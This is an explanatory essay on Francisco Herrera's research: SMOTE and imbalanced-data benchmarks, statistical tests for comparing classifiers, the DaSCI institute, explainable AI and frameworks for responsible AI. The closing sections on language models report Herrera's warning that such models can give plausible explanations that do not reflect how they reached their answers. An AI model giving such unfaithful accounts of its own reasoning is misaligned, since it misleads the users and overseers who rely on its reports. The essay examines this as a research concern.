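Whether SMOTE appears to work depends heavily on the measure. G-mean is the square root of the product of the share of sick patients found and the share of healthy patients cleared, so it depends on the classification threshold. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so it does not depend on a threshold. In Intharah and colleagues' benchmark, SMOTE outperformed no resampling in 83.5% of dataset-classifier combinations by G-mean, but in only 49.7% by ROC-AUC. For two strong classifiers that combine many decision trees, tuning the threshold without resampling gave a G-mean about 0.04 higher than SMOTE did.

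The largest independent comparison, published by György Kovács in 2019, is more favourable to SMOTE. He tested 85 oversampling methods on 104 datasets and found that SMOTE raised the average ROC-AUC of all four classifiers, for instance from 0.812 to 0.881 for a decision tree. SMOTE-IPF, one of Herrera's variants, was among the ten best methods. But the best variant for each classifier improved on plain SMOTE by only 0.003 to 0.009, and Kovács did not test strong tree ensembles or tuned thresholds. His results are compatible with the less favourable ones if SMOTE mainly helps weaker classifiers, as a 2022 preprint by Elor and Averbuch-Elor concluded about rebalancing in general.

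Herrera's work had anticipated part of this criticism. The 2012 comparison found that cost-sensitive learning works as well as resampling, and if so, there is little reason to create synthetic patients. The 2018 review also mentions that removing common cases distorts a model's probabilities, but it does not present this as a general problem with rebalancing, and it still calls SMOTE the "de facto" standard. That was a fair description of what researchers used, but SMOTE is now a poor choice for anyone with a strong classifier who needs to know a patient's actual risk.

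### Preprocessing very large datasets

SMOTE has to find each rare case's neighbours, which is difficult when the data are spread over many computers. In 2014 the usual framework for such data was MapReduce, in which each computer processes its own chunk (the "map" step) and a "reduce" step combines the results. That year Sara del Río, Herrera and colleagues published the first version of SMOTE for MapReduce. Each computer created new cases from its own chunk, so it could miss a close neighbour stored elsewhere. Fernández and colleagues acknowledge that this version scaled poorly, and that simply copying or removing examples had worked better than SMOTE on big data.

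Herrera's team used simple copying when it won a big-data competition at a 2014 workshop on evolutionary computation. The task was to predict which parts of a protein touch when it folds. The training data had 32 million examples with 631 features, and only about 2% were contacts. The team copied contacts to balance the classes, used an evolutionary algorithm to weight the features, and trained a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) on the most useful ones. Isaac Triguero, who now directs DaSCI, was first author of the paper on the method. The competition scored entries by multiplying the share of contacts found by the share of non-contacts recognised. Like G-mean, this score rewards a well-placed threshold, so the win is not evidence that copying gives accurate probabilities.

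### Telling whether one algorithm is better

Most papers on new algorithms report results on many datasets, and usually no algorithm wins on all of them. An average accuracy can mislead, because one dataset with extreme results can dominate it. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommended ranking the algorithms on each dataset and comparing their average ranks. Suppose three algorithms, A, B and C, compete on ten datasets:

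| Algorithm | Times first | Times second | Times third | Average rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 7 | 3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2.2 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2.5 |

If the algorithms were equally good, their average ranks would all be close to 2. The Friedman test measures how far they are from this. With k algorithms, N datasets and average ranks R, its statistic is

12N / (k(k + 1)) × (ΣR² − k(k + 1)²/4).

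Here the statistic is 10 × (1.69 + 4.84 + 6.25 − 12) = 7.8. If the algorithms were equally good, it would be at least 6.2 less than 5% of the time, so at least two of them probably do differ.

To find out where, researchers compare the algorithms in pairs. They divide each difference in average rank by √(k(k + 1)/6N), which is 0.447 here, and look up the p-value. This is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two algorithms are equally good. But three tests at the 5% level have up to a 14% chance of at least one false alarm if they are independent, and ten tests have a 40% chance. The limit for each p-value therefore has to be stricter, and there are several ways to set it:

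| Pair | Difference in rank | p-value | Nemenyi limit | Holm limit | Shaffer limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and C | 1.2 | 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.044 | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| B and C | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.017 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Nemenyi's method, in its simplest form, divides 5% by the number of pairs to set the limit for each p-value. Holm's method starts with the smallest p-value, raises the limit after each significant result and stops at the first result that isn't significant. Both find a difference only between A and C. Shaffer's method also uses the logical relations between the pairs. If A and C differ, B can't be equal to both, so at most one of the two remaining pairs can be equal. Only one false positive is then possible, so the limit for A and B can be the full 5%. Shaffer's method therefore finds that A is better than B as well.

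Demšar recommended Nemenyi's method for comparing all pairs of classifiers. In *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"*, García and Herrera (2008) objected that it misses too many real differences, and introduced machine-learning researchers to Shaffer's method and a stronger one by Bergmann and Hommel. They compared five classifiers on 30 datasets, which gives ten pairs. Nemenyi's method found four differences, Holm's five, Shaffer's six and Bergmann and Hommel's eight. Those eight differences separated the classifiers into two good ones, two middling ones and one bad one.

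This was an improvement because all four methods keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, provided researchers choose the method before they see the results. Bergmann and Hommel's method also needs much more computation as the number of algorithms grows, since it has to check 51 combinations of possible equalities for five algorithms and 21,146 for nine.

Herrera and colleagues wrote further guides for evolutionary algorithms, including one with a method for comparing how quickly two algorithms approach a solution. The method records the difference between their results at several points during the search and tests for a trend.

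### The Bayesian criticism

Demšar himself later turned against significance tests. *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016), which he co-wrote, called on machine-learning researchers to abandon them. Researchers want to know how probable it is that one algorithm is better than another, and a p-value doesn't give that probability. Two different algorithms are also practically never exactly equal, so with enough data almost any comparison becomes significant. In one of the paper's examples, the p-value fell from 0.077 with 15 test results to 0.048 with 100, although the difference in accuracy was below one percentage point and of no practical interest. A high p-value doesn't show that two algorithms are equally good either, since there may be too little data to detect a difference.

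Bayesian tests start from a prior assumption and update it with the results. In the example above, A beat B on eight of the ten datasets. Suppose six of these wins were by more than one percentage point, B had one such win, and the other three results were practical ties. A simple Bayesian sign test adds one imaginary tie as its prior assumption. It then gives a 74% probability that a clear win for A is the most common outcome, 25% for a practical tie and 1% for a clear win for B. These probabilities are easier to interpret than a p-value of 0.044, and they make the evidence for A look considerably weaker.

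But the result depends on choices that need justification. Without the imaginary tie, the probability for A rises from 74% to about 85%. A different definition of a practical tie would also change the probability.

*Recent Trends in the Use of Statistical Tests* (Carrasco, García and colleagues, 2020), on which Herrera was last author, takes up the criticism. It repeats the main objections to p-values and adds that researchers can make a trivial improvement significant by including more test problems. Carrasco and colleagues provide both traditional and Bayesian tests in a free software package, rNPBST, and demonstrate them on the results of a 2017 optimisation competition. They are less radical than Benavoli and colleagues, presenting the Bayesian tests as an alternative with the drawback that users need a deeper understanding of statistics.

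### KEEL and its influence

Many researchers encountered these methods through KEEL (Knowledge Extraction based on Evolutionary Learning), free software that Herrera's group developed with other Spanish universities. It lets users run preprocessing methods, learning algorithms and statistical tests without programming them. By 2008 it included many methods for selecting examples. It also came with datasets already split into training and test parts, so that different researchers could run the same experiment.

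Intharah and colleagues' audit of 71 studies of imbalanced data suggests that KEEL helped improve how algorithms are compared. KEEL's datasets first appear in the studies from 2013, and 67% of the studies published since 2021 use them. The share of studies with fewer than ten real datasets fell from 64% before 2010 to 4% since 2021, and the share without a significance test fell from 64% to 17% over the same period. Other developments also contributed, including Demšar's guide and the later move to Python software.

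Better statistical tests did not make the conclusions much more trustworthy. Of the 69 studies in the audit that propose a method, 68 report that their own method is the best overall. In about half of all the studies, researchers chose settings based on results from the same data they used for the final evaluation. Significance tests can't correct for this, whether they use p-values or Bayesian probabilities. The practice has become more common, rising from 36% of studies before 2010 to 54% since 2021.

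## The DaSCI institute and the work on explainable and trustworthy AI

DaSCI began in 2017, when Herrera's group joined three others. The University of Granada's governing council approved the institute on 30 October of that year. The founding proposal, Universidad de Granada's *Creación del Instituto Andaluz Interuniversitario en Data Science and Computational Intelligence* (2017), lists two groups from Granada and two from the University of Jaén:

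| Group | University | Head in 2017 | Field |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCI2S | Granada | Francisco Herrera | Soft computing and intelligent information systems |
| SIPBA | Granada | Juan Manuel Górriz | Signal processing and biomedical applications |
| SIMiDat | Jaén | María José del Jesus | Intelligent systems and data mining |
| Sinbad² | Jaén | Luis Martínez | Fuzzy decision analysis |

Martínez had developed the 2-tuple model with Herrera, so the institute partly formalised existing collaborations. The proposal set out five research areas: data science and big data, computational intelligence, social media mining, decision making, and applications. The applications included diagnosing neurodegenerative diseases, forensic identification and railways.

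The University of Córdoba joined later and approved the institute's rules in September 2021. DaSCI's *Organization* shows a simpler structure with three research areas: data science and big data, computational intelligence, and applications. The rectors of all three universities sit on the governing board.

Isaac Triguero was appointed to succeed Herrera as director on 16 May 2026, according to Universidad de Granada's *Nombramientos* (2026). DaSCI's *Isaac Triguero Velázquez* states that Triguero earned a doctorate at Granada in 2014 with a thesis on evolutionary algorithms for data preprocessing, and worked in Ghent and Nottingham before returning in 2022. Triguero co-leads three projects on general-purpose AI (systems that can handle many different tasks), with combined funding of about €2 million. The largest, IAFER (€1.6 million), also supported Herrera's work on responsible AI.

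### The 2019 survey of explainable AI

Explainable AI (XAI) covers methods that make a model's workings or decisions understandable. A rule such as "if the room is warm, cool a little" can be understood just by reading it, but a deep neural network computes its answers using millions of numerical settings, none of which means much to a human reader.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez et al., 2019) reviews about 400 publications on the subject. Herrera is the last of its twelve authors, and it appeared in *Information Fusion*, a journal he edited. By July 2024 the survey had more than 7,200 citations, according to DaSCI's *The International Summer School organised by the University of Granada* (2024). Only four of the authors worked in Granada, although DaSCI credits the survey to a Granada team led by Herrera. The corresponding author, Javier Del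 Ser, was at Tecnalia, a Basque research centre.

The survey's main contribution is its definition of explainable AI, which says that a system is explainable to a given audience if it produces details or reasons that make its functioning "clear or easy to understand". Barredo Arrieta and colleagues started from a dictionary definition of "explanation" and noticed that the audience determines both which details are relevant and whether those details make anything clear. For example, a list of the inputs that most influenced a diagnosis may help an engineer find a fault but mean nothing to the patient.

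One drawback of the definition, which the survey acknowledges, is that understanding is hard to measure objectively. People can also find an explanation clear and still be wrong about how the system works.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues then divide models into those that are transparent on their own and those that need explaining afterwards ("post-hoc"). They distinguish three levels of transparency. A person can work through a simulatable model, such as a decision tree with five questions, from start to finish. In a decomposable model, each input, setting and calculation makes sense on its own, even if there are too many to work through. With an algorithmically transparent model, people understand the procedure that produces the answers but may not be able to follow every part of it.

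SHAP, a popular post-hoc method, divides a prediction among the inputs. Suppose a classifier predicts a 10% risk of kidney failure for the average patient. For one patient, it predicts 20% from age alone, 30% from a blood test alone and 60% from both. Age adds 10 percentage points if it comes first and 30 if it comes after the blood test, so SHAP credits it with the average, 20. The blood test adds 20 or 40, so it gets 30. These credits add up to the difference between 10% and 60%, but they don't show that the two inputs reinforce each other, adding 50 points together when they add only 10 and 20 separately.

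The survey ends with responsible AI, which it treats as a set of principles for using AI in real organisations, including explainability, fairness, accountability and privacy. These principles can conflict, since a detailed explanation may reveal confidential information about the model or the people in its data.

### Can explanations mislead?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, had already objected to post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions in fields such as medicine and criminal justice. She wants people to use transparent models instead.

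One argument about accuracy is that a post-hoc explanation can't match the original model everywhere, because a perfect match would make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and users don't know which cases those are.

An explanation can reproduce a model's predictions but give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose a model uses age and criminal history to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the American data that Rudin studied, so a second model could use race to reproduce most of the predictions. The explanation would then be that a defendant is high-risk because they are black, although the first model never used race.

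Rudin also disputes that transparency usually reduces performance, a trade-off accepted in the 2019 survey. On tabular data with meaningful columns, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 inputs, but Rudin reports that three simple rules about age and past crimes are equally accurate. Complexity also makes mistakes more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries at random, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error.

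Herrera concedes much of this in his later papers. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023), a manifesto with Herrera among its 19 authors, states that explainability alone is not enough to make AI trustworthy and reports that many applications favour models that are interpretable by design. But it also gives a good example of what post-hoc explanations can do. When researchers highlighted the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier, they found that it recognised horses by a copyright watermark. An incomplete explanation can still expose a fault like this one, but using it as proof that a decision was sound is much riskier.

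Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, takes up the problem for large language models, which can explain themselves in fluent prose. He distinguishes four qualities of an explanation. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and says that the applicant's income is too low:

- The explanation is plausible if the applicant finds it understandable and convincing.
- It is truthful if the income really is low.
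- It is faithful if the income really led the model to reject the application.
- It is contrastive if it shows why the model chose rejection over approval.

An explanation can be plausible and truthful without being faithful. Herrera warns that language models can give convincing explanations that don't reflect how they reached their answers. Rudin had earlier raised essentially the same objection in a different setting.

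Herrera argues that some opacity will remain and that institutions have to manage it. He takes from Boge (2022) a distinction between two sources of opacity. The first is training, which people can make less opaque, for instance by documenting how they prepared the data. The second is the way a network stores knowledge in its weights, and Herrera calls this opacity of representation irreducible. That may be too strong, because the same paper surveys mechanistic interpretability, the research into what the parts of a network do, and each success there leaves less opacity to manage.

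This is a reasonable answer for language models, because no transparent model can do the same work. It is much weaker for credit scoring or patient records, where a transparent model may do just as well. In those cases, anyone who wants to use an opaque model should first have to show that a transparent one performs worse.

More recently, Herrera has shifted his emphasis from single explanations to how people and AI systems work together. In *Co-Explainers*, Herrera, García and colleagues (2026) argue that many harms arise from this interaction, for instance when people rely too much on a system, and that one-off explanations are poorly suited to preventing them. They propose interactive explanations instead. A doctor who can ask follow-up questions has a better chance of noticing a contradiction, but a model can also give consistent answers that misrepresent how it reached its output.

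### A framework for responsible AI systems

Herrera and five co-authors also developed a framework for how an organisation could build and supervise a high-risk AI system. They first presented it in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser et al., 2025) and revised it in January 2026 as *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems*. The revised version has five parts: domain definition, trustworthy AI design, auditability, accountability and governance.

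Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues use "trustworthy AI" for the methods and requirements that make a system lawful, ethical and robust. A responsible AI system is one that people can audit and hold someone accountable for, from its design through to its use, under the rules of its field. For a hospital that wants software to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, the process could look like this:

1. The hospital defines the conditions in which the software may operate, an idea that is common in self-driving cars. They might be X-rays of adults from two types of machine. If the software receives an X-ray of a child, it should warn the user or decline to answer.
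2. The developers check the quality of the data. They may train the model only on information that was available at the time of each decision. If the records include antibiotics that doctors prescribed after diagnosing pneumonia, the model can look excellent in tests and then fail on new patients.
3. They design the system around seven European requirements: human oversight, robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental wellbeing, and accountability. A radiologist might make the final diagnosis, for instance, and the developers might test accuracy separately for men and women.
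4. Before the hospital uses the software, auditors check it against medical regulations, general AI law and the conditions from step 1. Certification is the goal of this stage.
5. Once the software is in use, the hospital monitors its results. If it starts missing cases, staff limit the harm and look for the cause. The developers may have to redefine the conditions of use or collect better data, and the new version then needs another audit.

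Governance applies to all these steps. It includes the hospital's own risk management and ethics committee as well as outside rules.

The fifth step is the most valuable because a system can deteriorate after passing an audit. Software that found 92% of pneumonia cases in the audit might find only 80% after the hospital buys new X-ray machines. If the software were approved only once, at the start, nobody might notice the drop.

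However, the framework doesn't specify how large a drop is acceptable. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues acknowledge that auditors still need metrics for each kind of high-risk use and that researchers have paid little attention to certification. For now, a hospital can use the framework as a thorough checklist, but completing it would not show that the software is safe.

### LoBOX and acceptable opacity

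Some systems will remain opaque even after careful design. Herrera and Reyes Calderón, who works at Comillas Pontifical University in Madrid, argue in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) that this can be acceptable under the right supervision. They call their proposal LoBOX, for "Lack of Belief: Opacity & eXplainability".

Herrera and Calderón distinguish accidental opacity from opacity "per se". Accidental opacity has avoidable causes, such as poor documentation or secrecy. A welfare agency that rejects applicants without giving a reason can fix this by providing specific reasons and a way to appeal. Opacity per se comes from the model's complexity, and it persists even if experts can inspect every number in the model.

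LoBOX has three stages. Developers first remove accidental opacity. They then restrict where people may use the model and examine it with tools such as SHAP. In the third stage, outside audits, human oversight and a right to challenge decisions are supposed to give people grounds for trusting a system they don't understand. If audits or complaints reveal a problem, the organisation goes back to an earlier stage.

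Each role gets its own kind of explanation. Developers and auditors get technical detail, while patients and citizens get plain-language reasons and instructions for appealing. Herrera and Calderón take this division from Biecek and Samek, who call the first kind RED and the second BLUE.

In one of the paper's scenarios, a health agency uses a complex model to decide how urgently patients need a specialist. The model gives low priority to a 62-year-old with chronic kidney disease. A SHAP analysis leads to the cause. The model gave poor kidney function too little weight because younger patients with similar test results had often recovered without treatment. The doctor refers the patient anyway, and an ethics board later reviews the case.

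This example is less reassuring than Herrera and Calderón suggest. SHAP can show that kidney function had little effect on the recommendation, but someone has to examine the training data to find out why. The recommendation also looked suspicious from the start, given the patient's age and illnesses, and a more plausible error might have gone unnoticed.

The agency may not need an opaque model, since Rudin expects simple models to do well on data like medical records. Herrera and Calderón recommend designing for transparency in the first stage, but they mention simpler algorithms only as a remedy when oversight has found the opacity unacceptable. It would make more sense to try simpler algorithms first.

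LoBOX only partly fits the 2019 survey. Both treat explanation as relative to an audience, and Herrera and Calderón cite the survey's definition in support. But that definition requires an explanation to make the system's functioning clear. In another scenario, banks use a model that gives similar loan applicants very different explanations, which customers can't understand. The regulator responds with public figures on approval rates, audits and an ombudsperson. These measures may protect applicants better than a bad explanation would, but they don't make clear how the model works, so it remains unexplained by the 2019 standard. LoBOX is therefore mostly a policy for systems that don't meet the survey's definition.

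Herrera and Calderón compare such trust to trust in vaccines, which people accept without understanding the biochemistry. The comparison is good only if the AI system's results are tested as rigorously as vaccines. Herrera and Calderón acknowledge that LoBOX is still a theoretical proposal and that trust in institutions is low in many parts of the world. Where it is low, they suggest citizen juries and similar panels, which could check whether explanations are fair and understandable.

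### Government advice and public positions

Herrera has advised the Spanish government on AI for several years. DaSCI (2020) announced on 20 July 2020 that the government had chosen him for its AI advisory council. Biographies from Isdefe and La Moncloa, the seat of the Spanish government, list his membership as 2021 to 2023. The announcement is better evidence of when the government chose him, but his membership may have formally started later.

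By April 2026 Herrera was one of four vice-presidents of a newer committee, the *Comité Asesor del Laboratorio de Ideas en IA*, which advises an AI "ideas laboratory" under Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA. La Moncloa lists him among the committee's academic members, who serve for one year. Its task is to promote evidence-based analysis of how AI affects equality, ethics, the economy and society.

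Herrera's views on regulation appear mainly in papers with co-authors. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues call the EU's AI Act the most developed regulation to date and build their framework on it. The act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans some uses, such as social scoring by governments, imposes strict duties on high-risk systems and places few requirements on systems such as spam filters. The researchers want regulation and innovation to converge, although safety rules can delay useful products. They favour regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test high-risk systems under official supervision, but note that these still lack guidelines for fast and effective audits.

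The same paper covers the AI risks of discrimination, privacy violations, cyberattacks and misaligned systems that pursue unintended goals. It says that human decision-making remains crucial in high-risk situations. Herrera and Calderón likewise write that AI should support human reasoning rather than replace it, and they call on policymakers to make intelligibility part of regulatory standards.

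On 17 February 2026 Herrera gave a 20-minute talk on the limits of large language models at Spain's Royal Academy of Engineering. The programme, *Foro de IA Generativa* (2026), lists his topics as risks, reasoning and trust in business settings. Language models have become much better at reasoning since then, so limits that applied in February may already be out of date. His 2025 warning about plausible but unfaithful explanations will probably stay relevant longer, because a more capable model can also give more convincing reasons that had nothing to do with its answer.
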